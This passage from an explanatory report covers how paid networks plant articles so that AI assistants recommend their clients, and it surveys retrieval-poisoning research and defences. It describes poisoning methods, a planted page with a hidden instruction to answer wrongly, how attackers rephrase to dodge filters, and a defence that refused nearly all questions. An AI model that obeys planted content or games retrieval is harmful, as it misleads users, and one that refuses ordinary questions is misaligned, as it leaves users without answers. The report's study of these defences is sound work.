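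Almost nobody follows these accounts, and the median on Bilibili is nine followers. An advertiser would reach few human readers through them, but an assistant can retrieve an article that hardly anyone has read. Recommendation articles, which rank products or answer a question about which one to buy, made up 16 percent of placements on the network's main Bilibili accounts in 2024. The share rose to 57 percent in 2025, while Chinese assistants were adding web search. Most clients sell ordinary things, such as bicycles, cat food and skin cream, but health products account for 17 percent of placements for lesser-known brands and financial services for 14 percent.

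Tang and colleagues asked nine assistants the kind of question that the network's articles are meant to answer, such as which brand of road bike is best. The assistants cited 1,580 pages that the researchers could open. How many of these came from the network depends on what counts:

| What counts as the network's page | All nine assistants | Wenxin | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| A known network account wrote it | 4.5% | 18% | 0% |
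| Also likely copies, judged by title or byline | 7.2% | 22% | 2% |
| Also any page that names the client | 20% | 38% | 5% |

The lowest figure misses copies on sites the researchers did not search, and the highest includes genuine coverage of real brands. All the figures cover only questions the network had targeted, so the share across all questions people ask must be far smaller. The platform's owner also matters. Among network accounts that had posted for these clients, 13 of the 62 on Baijiahao were cited by at least one assistant, compared with 4 of the 391 on Bilibili.

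For 14 other clients with long campaigns, the researchers compared how often the client and a leading brand in the same category appeared in assistants' answers. Across 334 answers from eight assistants, the clients appeared in 52 percent and the leaders in 68 percent. The clients' rate looks high for lesser-known brands, but the placements may not have caused it. Some of the clients have independent coverage, and nobody knows how often the assistants would have named them without the placements. With only 14 questions, the gap between clients and leaders is also not statistically significant.

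Clients with more placements were not mentioned more often. In some categories clients appeared in at least 79 percent of answers and in others at most 17 percent, regardless of how many placements they had. Liu and colleagues had found that citations rose from 24 with one post to 128 with 20 posts on the same platform, but they used a different invented subject for each number of posts, so the choice of subject could explain part of the increase. In real markets, a vendor's customers may be paying for extra placements that don't increase their mentions.

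One bicycle maker's campaign involved 188 accounts and 1,185 placements, many of which called the brand the "king" of a hierarchy of makers. Wenxin repeated the hierarchy in two of three runs, while Google's AI Overviews named an established rival as king and attributed the client's title to commercial promotion. When the researchers asked whether a stock-advice client was reliable, 19 of 25 answers mentioned a penalty from its regulator, although the network had published articles defending the client. Assistants evidently use contrary evidence when it exists, but when the researchers asked which GEO vendors are good, 21 of 25 answers named at least one vendor that the network promotes.

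### Moderators, regulators and Google

The volunteer moderators of r/biohackers, a Reddit community about supplements and experimental drugs, were among the first to react. In late May 2026 they banned new posts on hormone replacement therapy and on peptides, which companies often sell on a grey market. Koebler (2026) reported in *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* that the moderators said companies were using the community to get into AI answers. Their account doesn't show whether any assistant changed its answers. The ban also stops honest members from starting new posts on these subjects, and it leaves the old threads in place, which are the kind of page that Zhang and colleagues altered in their tests.

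On 15 March 2026, the annual consumer-rights programme of China's state broadcaster showed a paid service that had made major assistants recommend a fictitious product within days. The country's internet regulator opened a campaign against misuse of AI at the end of April, and in September it named malicious marketing through GEO as a form of data poisoning. Chinese law already requires advertising to be recognisable as advertising, so an unlabelled placement can break the law even if everything in it is true.

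The network adapted by changing its titles. Tang and colleagues found that titles promising a ranking fell from 50 percent of placements on its main Bilibili accounts in December 2025 to 18 percent in September 2026, while titles phrased as a buyer's question became more common. The number of accounts posting each month did not fall after the broadcast. The bicycle maker's campaign kept its rankings until the first days of September, then dropped most of them almost at once, just as the regulator's bulletin came out. The timing suggests that the bulletin prompted the change but does not prove it.

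A filter trained on ranking articles would therefore have become much less effective within months. Coordination is harder to disguise. For the median lesser-known client on Bilibili, an account that posted about the client did so in the same week as another account 61.5 percent of the time, compared with the 29.4 percent expected if accounts had chosen their weeks independently. Tang and colleagues recommend that platforms screen accounts instead of articles, and that assistants treat pages from one coordinated group as a single source. Liu and colleagues suggest similar checks, such as looking for synchronised posts and limiting how much one domain can contribute. Neither team tested its proposals. Platforms are better placed to act because they can see each account's full history, while an assistant usually sees a few separate articles on a reputable host.

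On 15 May 2026, Google expanded its spam policy's definition of spam to include "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". Google's *Latest documentation updates* calls this a clarification that existing policies cover AI answers. The new wording applies only to Google Search, so a post aimed at ChatGPT doesn't violate the policy unless it breaks another rule.

Google says in a guide published the same day that its AI features use the same ranking and spam systems as the rest of search. It acknowledges that these features can show what people say about products in blogs, videos and forums, but says that seeking fake mentions there "isn't as helpful as it might seem". The experiment by Liu and colleagues a month earlier gives this claim some support. Once Google's AI search began citing the articles on the invented concept, it cited them in 45.5 percent of answers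 but repeated a made-up detail in only 6.1 percent, compared with 65.7 percent for Doubao.

Enforcement is harder on a forum than on a manipulator's own site. Google can demote or remove a site that breaks its rules, but it is unlikely to remove Reddit over a few dishonest comments. Its policy on site reputation abuse exempts forums and comment sections. A separate rule covers spam that users add to other people's sites, which Google says the owners are often unaware of. Google therefore has to find the individual post or rely on a moderator to do so. In October 2026, five months after the change, Tang and colleagues still traced 2 percent of the pages that AI Overviews cited to known network accounts. They had no figure from before May for comparison.

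## Weighting sources explicitly as a defence

Once moderators and platforms have decided which posts stay online, an assistant's developer controls how much weight each retrieved page gets. Many simple retrieval systems weight every page equally, passing the language model the texts closest in meaning to the question regardless of who wrote them.

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) showed in *PoisonedRAG* that a few false texts can mislead such a system. They added five texts for each targeted question to a database of 2,681,468 texts, and the language model gave the false answer they had chosen for 97 percent of the questions. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reports an effective attack with one text per question.

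Zou and colleagues assumed that the attacker could write to the database. That is realistic for a database built from Wikipedia or a forum, but less so for the open web, where a planted page first has to get past the search engine's spam defences. The retriever also used no authority score, so an encyclopedia article had no advantage over a planted text. Several research groups have since tried to add authority weights.

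### Fixed weights by type of source

The simplest way is to look the weight up in a table. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, multiply a document's similarity to the question by a weight for its type of source:

$$\text{score}(q,d) = \text{sim}(q,d) \times \lambda(s_d)$$

Here $q$ is the question, $d$ is the document and $s_d$ is the document's source type. The researchers chose the weights $\lambda$ by judgement, with health information in mind. The last column shows how much more similar to the question a document must be to rank equally with a journal article.

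| Type of source | Weight | Similarity needed, relative to a journal article |
|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed article | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Government | 0.90 | 1.06 |
| Established news | 0.75 | 1.27 |
| Organisation's report | 0.70 | 1.36 |
| Blog | 0.50 | 1.90 |
| User-generated content | 0.40 | 2.38 |
| Unknown | 0.35 | 2.71 |
| AI-generated | 0.30 | 3.17 |

Similarity can't exceed 1 on this scale, so a blog post can't outrank a journal article whose similarity is above 0.53. A page on an established news site can outrank a journal article with a similarity of up to 0.79. Moving a false claim from a blog to a rented section of a newspaper's site therefore raises its score by half, even if the text stays the same.

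The test used ten questions and 120 health documents, ten of them deliberately misleading. Weighting the sources raised the share of relevant documents among the top five from 0.48 to 0.72, but the misleading documents only dropped from 16 to 14 of the 50 places in the ten top-five lists. They lost places on four questions, kept the same number on four and gained on two.

The misleading documents all had labels worth 0.40 or less, so any journal article with a similarity above 0.42 would have outscored them. They probably kept their places on questions where the collection had few closely matching articles, which is the data void on a small scale.

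The method takes almost no compute to run, but it relies on correct labels. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon acknowledge that a manipulator can escape the penalty by getting a document falsely labelled as a more trusted type of source. In their test, misleading documents with such labels were harder to suppress.

### Scores that spread through a collection

A table that weights sources by type gives good and bad blogs the same weight. *AuthRank* (Jia, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) instead scores each document by the support it has in the rest of the collection. The collection consists of cyberattack reports, which rarely cite one another, so a language model infers citations by comparing pairs of documents on similar subjects. If the later document seems to continue the earlier one's discussion, the system records a citation with a weight between 0 and 1. It then runs PageRank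 on these citations.

Two adjustments are meant to help newer reports. Beyond a chosen age, a document loses 1 percent of its original score each month. The system also adds the average score of the authors' earlier documents. For each question, it retrieves twice as many passages as it needs, chosen by similarity, and keeps the half with the highest scores.

On a standard set of questions with one to five planted documents each, the scores improved accuracy by about 10 to 15 percent in most cases. That data had no authors or dates, so neither adjustment applied. The researchers also tested the system on five questions about hacker groups, using a collection of about 300 excerpts, with ten planted texts per question. The system answered four correctly and declined to answer the fifth, for which it had retrieved only planted texts. Inferring the citations can take a few hours at the start,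 but the system can then reuse the scores for many questions.

Jia and colleagues assume an attacker who doesn't know about the scores. On the web, a manipulator needs an honest site to add a link. Here, a document gains an endorsement whenever the model classifies a later document as building on it, and one party can write both documents. The ten planted texts for each question all pushed the same false answer, but the best of them scored 0.22 to 0.33, compared with 0.85 to 0.94 for the best honest source in the four answered cases. Agreement among a handful of texts was therefore not enough to earn a high score, but nobody had designed these texts to raise their scores. The model also sometimes linked honest documents to planted ones, largely because the planted ones contained true statements too, and such mistakes can act as attack edges that no honest author chose to create.

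ClaimTrust (Qian, Li and Wang, 2025) also spreads trust between documents, much as PageRank does. It allows several connections between the same two documents, and connections can be negative. Jia and colleagues found that this gave false claims high scores when they were mixed with many true ones. They also warn that attackers could use negative connections to lower the trust scores of legitimate documents.

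### Asking the language model

Language models have read about many websites during training, so they may already have learned which ones are reputable. *AuthorityBench* (Yao, Zhang and Bi, 2026) asked five open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters to judge the authority of 10,000 domains. It used Google Toolbar PageRank scores from public search-marketing tools as the correct answers. These scores are rounded, and Google no longer publishes them. The largest model's ratings had a rank correlation of up to 0.75 with these scores. When the models compared several domains at once, showing them text from the pages usually made their ratings worse.

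Yao and colleagues then tested whether these judgements improve answers. They collected 120 yes/no questions, mostly on subjects with a lot of misinformation, and ten web pages for each, deliberately mixing high and low PageRank. The table gives the share of correct answers when the model used all ten pages, only the page it had rated most relevant, or only the page it had rated most authoritative. The model rated authority from the pages' addresses alone.

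| Model | All ten pages | Most relevant page | Most authoritative page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53.3% | 48.3% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 58.3% | 51.7% | 76.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 55.0% | 63.3% | 70.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 50.8% | 37.5% | 64.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.5% | 42.5% | 63.3% |

When given all ten pages, the models did little better than chance. Choosing pages by authority improved their results by 6 to 18 percentage points, while choosing by relevance made four of the five models worse. The gain would probably be smaller on subjects where obscure sources are usually right. The models are also small by current standards.

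This test involved no attacker, but the models' errors suggest where one would start. Without page text, Qwen3-14B gave 34 social media platforms an average rating of 8.4, although their average PageRank was 6.0. Yao and colleagues attribute such overrating to famous brand names. A filter that uses only the address would therefore favour posts on well-known platforms, which is how Liu, Hong and colleagues got invented products into answers. The researchers suggest a somewhat stricter threshold for these sites.

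### Limiting what one page can do

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents RobustRAG, which limits the influence of each page instead of estimating its authority. The language model answers the question several times, each time from a different page or small group of pages, so a planted page can corrupt only one of the answers. The system then combines the answers.

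A majority vote is enough for a yes/no question. Suppose a search for the berries returns ten pages, one of them planted. If six of the honest pages call the berries poisonous and three call them edible, the planted page can only narrow the vote to six against four. The majority answer wins as long as its lead among the honest pages is larger than the number of planted pages.

Longer answers are harder to count because two of them can say the same thing in different words. One version of RobustRAG extracts keywords from the separate answers, counts each at most once per answer, and drops the rare ones. The model then writes the final answer from the remaining keywords alone. A planted page can raise any keyword's count by only one, so the researchers can work out every set of keywords an attacker could produce and check the worst resulting answer.

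RobustRAG answered 71 percent of a set of questions about recent news correctly when nobody attacked. For 38 percent of the questions, the researchers could prove that the answer would stay correct whatever an attacker wrote. The tests mainly allowed one planted page in ten. With RobustRAG, known attacks succeeded about 10 percent of the time, down from over 90 percent.

Xiang and colleagues ignore search rank because attackers can manipulate it. An attacker therefore gains nothing from acquired authority once a page has been retrieved. But their guarantee counts each page separately, so one person with five sites has five votes. The guarantee also requires useful honest pages to outnumber planted ones, which they don't in a data void.

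Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, think search rank is worth using, because search engines have spent more than two decades making high positions hard to reach by fraud. Their system works in four steps:

1. The language model answers the question from each page separately.
2. A second model checks every pair of answers for contradictions.
3. The system finds the largest set of pages whose answers don't contradict each other. If several sets are equally large, it prefers the one with higher-ranked pages.
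4. The language model writes the final answer from that set.

Twenty pages have about a million possible subsets, which a computer can check in milliseconds. If at most a fifth of the pages are planted and the contradiction checker is accurate enough, the chance that a planted page gets into the selected set falls exponentially as the number of pages grows. With a perfect checker, the system would select exactly the honest pages whenever they were in the majority.

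For longer lists, the system draws 20 random pairs of pages and compares the answers from the pairs. Each page is 10 percent less likely to be drawn than the one above it. In a list of 50, the first page has about a 10 percent chance on each of the 40 draws, and the last page has a 0.06 percent chance. The first page therefore comes up at least once for 98.6 percent of questions, and the last for 2.3 percent.

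The table shows the percentage of correct answers from a small model, Mistral-7B, on 50 pages about recent news. One page contained a hidden instruction to give a wrong answer.

| Rank of the planted page | No defence | RobustRAG | ReliabilityRAG | Questions for which ReliabilityRAG selected the planted page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No planted page | 67 | 51 | 72 | – |
| 1 | 41 | 48 | 54 | 61.4% |
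| 25 | 20 | 51 | 68 | 12.3% |
| 50 | 9 | 51 | 72 | 0.8% |

(Without a defence, the lowest-ranked page did the most damage. Shen and colleagues suspect that this model pays most attention to the end of its input.)

ReliabilityRAG's score doesn't drop when the planted page is at the bottom of the list, but it drops 18 points when the page is at the top. RobustRAG loses at most 3 points wherever the page is, but it starts from a much lower score. In this example, weighting by rank therefore gives better answers even when the attacker holds first place. In a biography-writing test with the same model, however, ReliabilityRAG scored 57.5 out of 100 with the planted page on top, while RobustRAG scored 59.4.

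This is the only authority-based defence tested against an attacker who had already acquired authority. The test was limited, though, because Shen and colleagues put the planted pages at the bottom of the list whenever there were several. They also tried an attack on the contradiction checker. It got the top-ranked page selected for 72.4 percent of questions, but accuracy didn't fall, because the vaguer wording that got past the checker was also less persuasive.

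With 50 pages, the defence raised the typical time per question from 0.25 to 1.32 seconds. Shen and colleagues assume that high positions in search results are hard to reach, but how hard depends on the subject. In the study of searches for prescription drugs, about half of Google's results were on hacked sites.

### Reading the text instead

Other defences examine a page's wording instead of its source. Zheng, Zhao and Yang (2026), in *Counter-GEO-Bench*, tested several of them on 247 questions with five search results each. A language model rewrote one result in the style of generative engine optimization and added a false claim. It also wrote a similarly polished version with the facts intact, to check whether a defence would block honest pages too. Without a defence, the false claim succeeded 55.7 percent of the time across three open models, counting a hedged or partly correct answer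 as half a success.

| Defence | Attack success rate | Relative change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.7% | – |
| Granite Guardian (IBM) | 54.0% | −3.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | 52.5% | −5.7% |
| C-GEO Guard | 29.2% | −47.6% |

The two standard guardrails look for harmful or forbidden content, which a fluent false statement about a product does not contain. On one of the three models, Granite Guardian made the outcome worse for 74 questions and better for 57. The researchers attribute this to it sometimes removing passages that contradicted the false claim. A fourth defence, NeMo Self-Check, asks the model whether its answer agrees with the retrieved pages. It cut attack success by 9.1 percent on two models, but on the third it refused 98.4 percent of questions even without an attack.

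Zheng and colleagues built C-GEO Guard, a small model trained to tell false rewrites from honest ones, to counter this threat. It blocked 10.3 percent of passages when an attack was present and 2.3 percent when there was none, and the quality of answers hardly changed. When the attack pages followed independently written instructions, the reduction shrank to 32.0 percent. Nobody tested the model against an attacker who writes to evade it.

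The benchmark would overstate how well any source-weighting defence works, because the researchers disguised the addresses of some attack pages. When a page chosen for the attack came from Wikipedia or a government or university site, they changed its address to look like that of a blog or review site. Under the fixed weights above, the new address alone would lower the page's weight from 0.90 to 0.50. A false page on a trusted host would keep its high weight, and only a defence that checks the text could stop it.

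Li, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation*, report that their system, GEO Defender, cut the attack success rate from 50.3 to 6.2 percent across five recent models and seven rewriting methods. This effect is much larger, but the two results aren't comparable, because Li and colleagues count an attack as successful if the answer uses a rewritten page as a source, even though the page's facts are unchanged.

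GEO Defender trains a ranking model to place original pages above rewritten ones. It also gives the language model written advice drawn from earlier successes and failures. With this defence, answers used other pages 94 percent as much as before the attack, compared with 88 percent without a defence. A plain warning in the instructions worked less well. On GPT-5.5, it lowered the attack's success rate from 45 to 36 percent, but it also cut the use of honest pages from 90 to 72 percent.

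The test counted every rewritten page as an attack, so it can't show what happens to honest sites that polish their text. Li and colleagues note that optimization and manipulation work by the same mechanism but differ in intent. If the botanical garden adds statistics and clearer headings to its warning about the berries, GEO Defender might demote the warning, whereas source weights at least wouldn't penalise the garden for writing well.

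### Newcomers who are right

A botanist might discover that a berry long considered edible is poisonous and announce it on a new blog. If an established news site still calls the berry edible, then under the fixed weights the blog post would need to be 1.5 times as similar to the question as the news page to score as high. Source weighting favours established sources whether or not they are right. The harm is greater in an assistant than in a search engine, because the user may never learn that the blog exists.

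Jia and colleagues acknowledge that a new report by an author with no earlier documents in the collection gets a low score for the same reason that a planted one does. They call this a real drawback in their field, where the first report of an attack matters most. They did not measure how many correct reports their system suppresses. Yao and colleagues add that PageRank is slow to give new authorities high scores and can underrate a respected specialist blog. TrustRank also demoted many honest pages.

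Adjusting the weights based on retrieval results can make matters worse. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon updated theirs after each question according to whether the retrieved documents had been relevant. After ten questions, the weight for journals had risen from 0.95 to 1.00 and the weight for government sources from 0.90 to 0.995. The weight for blogs stayed at 0.50 because no blog had reached the top five, so it was never updated.

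AuthRank's two adjustments give newcomers limited help. Time decay lowers old scores but does not raise new ones. At 1 percent a month, an established report with 20 times a newcomer's score takes 95 months to fall to the newcomer's level. The author bonus helps a new finding only if it comes from a known expert.

It is better to apply weights only among pages already relevant to the question, as AuthRank does. An obscure report on a subject nobody else covers can then still reach the model, which can say that the evidence is thin. In one test, an attacker published a blog post calling a malicious web address harmless before anyone else had written about it. Given the authority scores, the system answered that it did not know. It would probably have given the same answer if the blog had been honest, but a user who gets that answer can keep looking.

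This doesn't help a newcomer who contradicts established sources. ReliabilityRAG would normally discard a lone dissenter, because it looks for the largest set of pages that agree. Shen and colleagues suggest that a future version could detect several large, highly ranked sets of agreeing pages and present each view. That would protect a minority school of thought, but not a botanist who dissents alone.

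Language models' own ratings can correct some of the bias. Qwen3-32B rated a regional education department in China 9, although the department's PageRank was only 2 because few sites link to it. An official domain name makes such a source easy to recognise, but an independent expert usually has no comparable marker.

How much weight to give established sources should depend on how often low-authority dissenters are right and how much harm each kind of error does. If one in 20 is right, ignoring them all avoids 19 false claims for every true one it suppresses, which is worthwhile unless missing a true claim does more than 19 times as much harm as repeating a false one. Missing a true claim about running shoes probably isn't that harmful, but missing a true warning about poisonous berries might be, since somebody who believes a false warning only goes without the berries, while somebody who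 never hears a true one may be poisoned. An assistant could therefore require less authority for a warning of danger than for a claim of safety, although manipulators could exploit that rule to spread false alarms about a rival's product.
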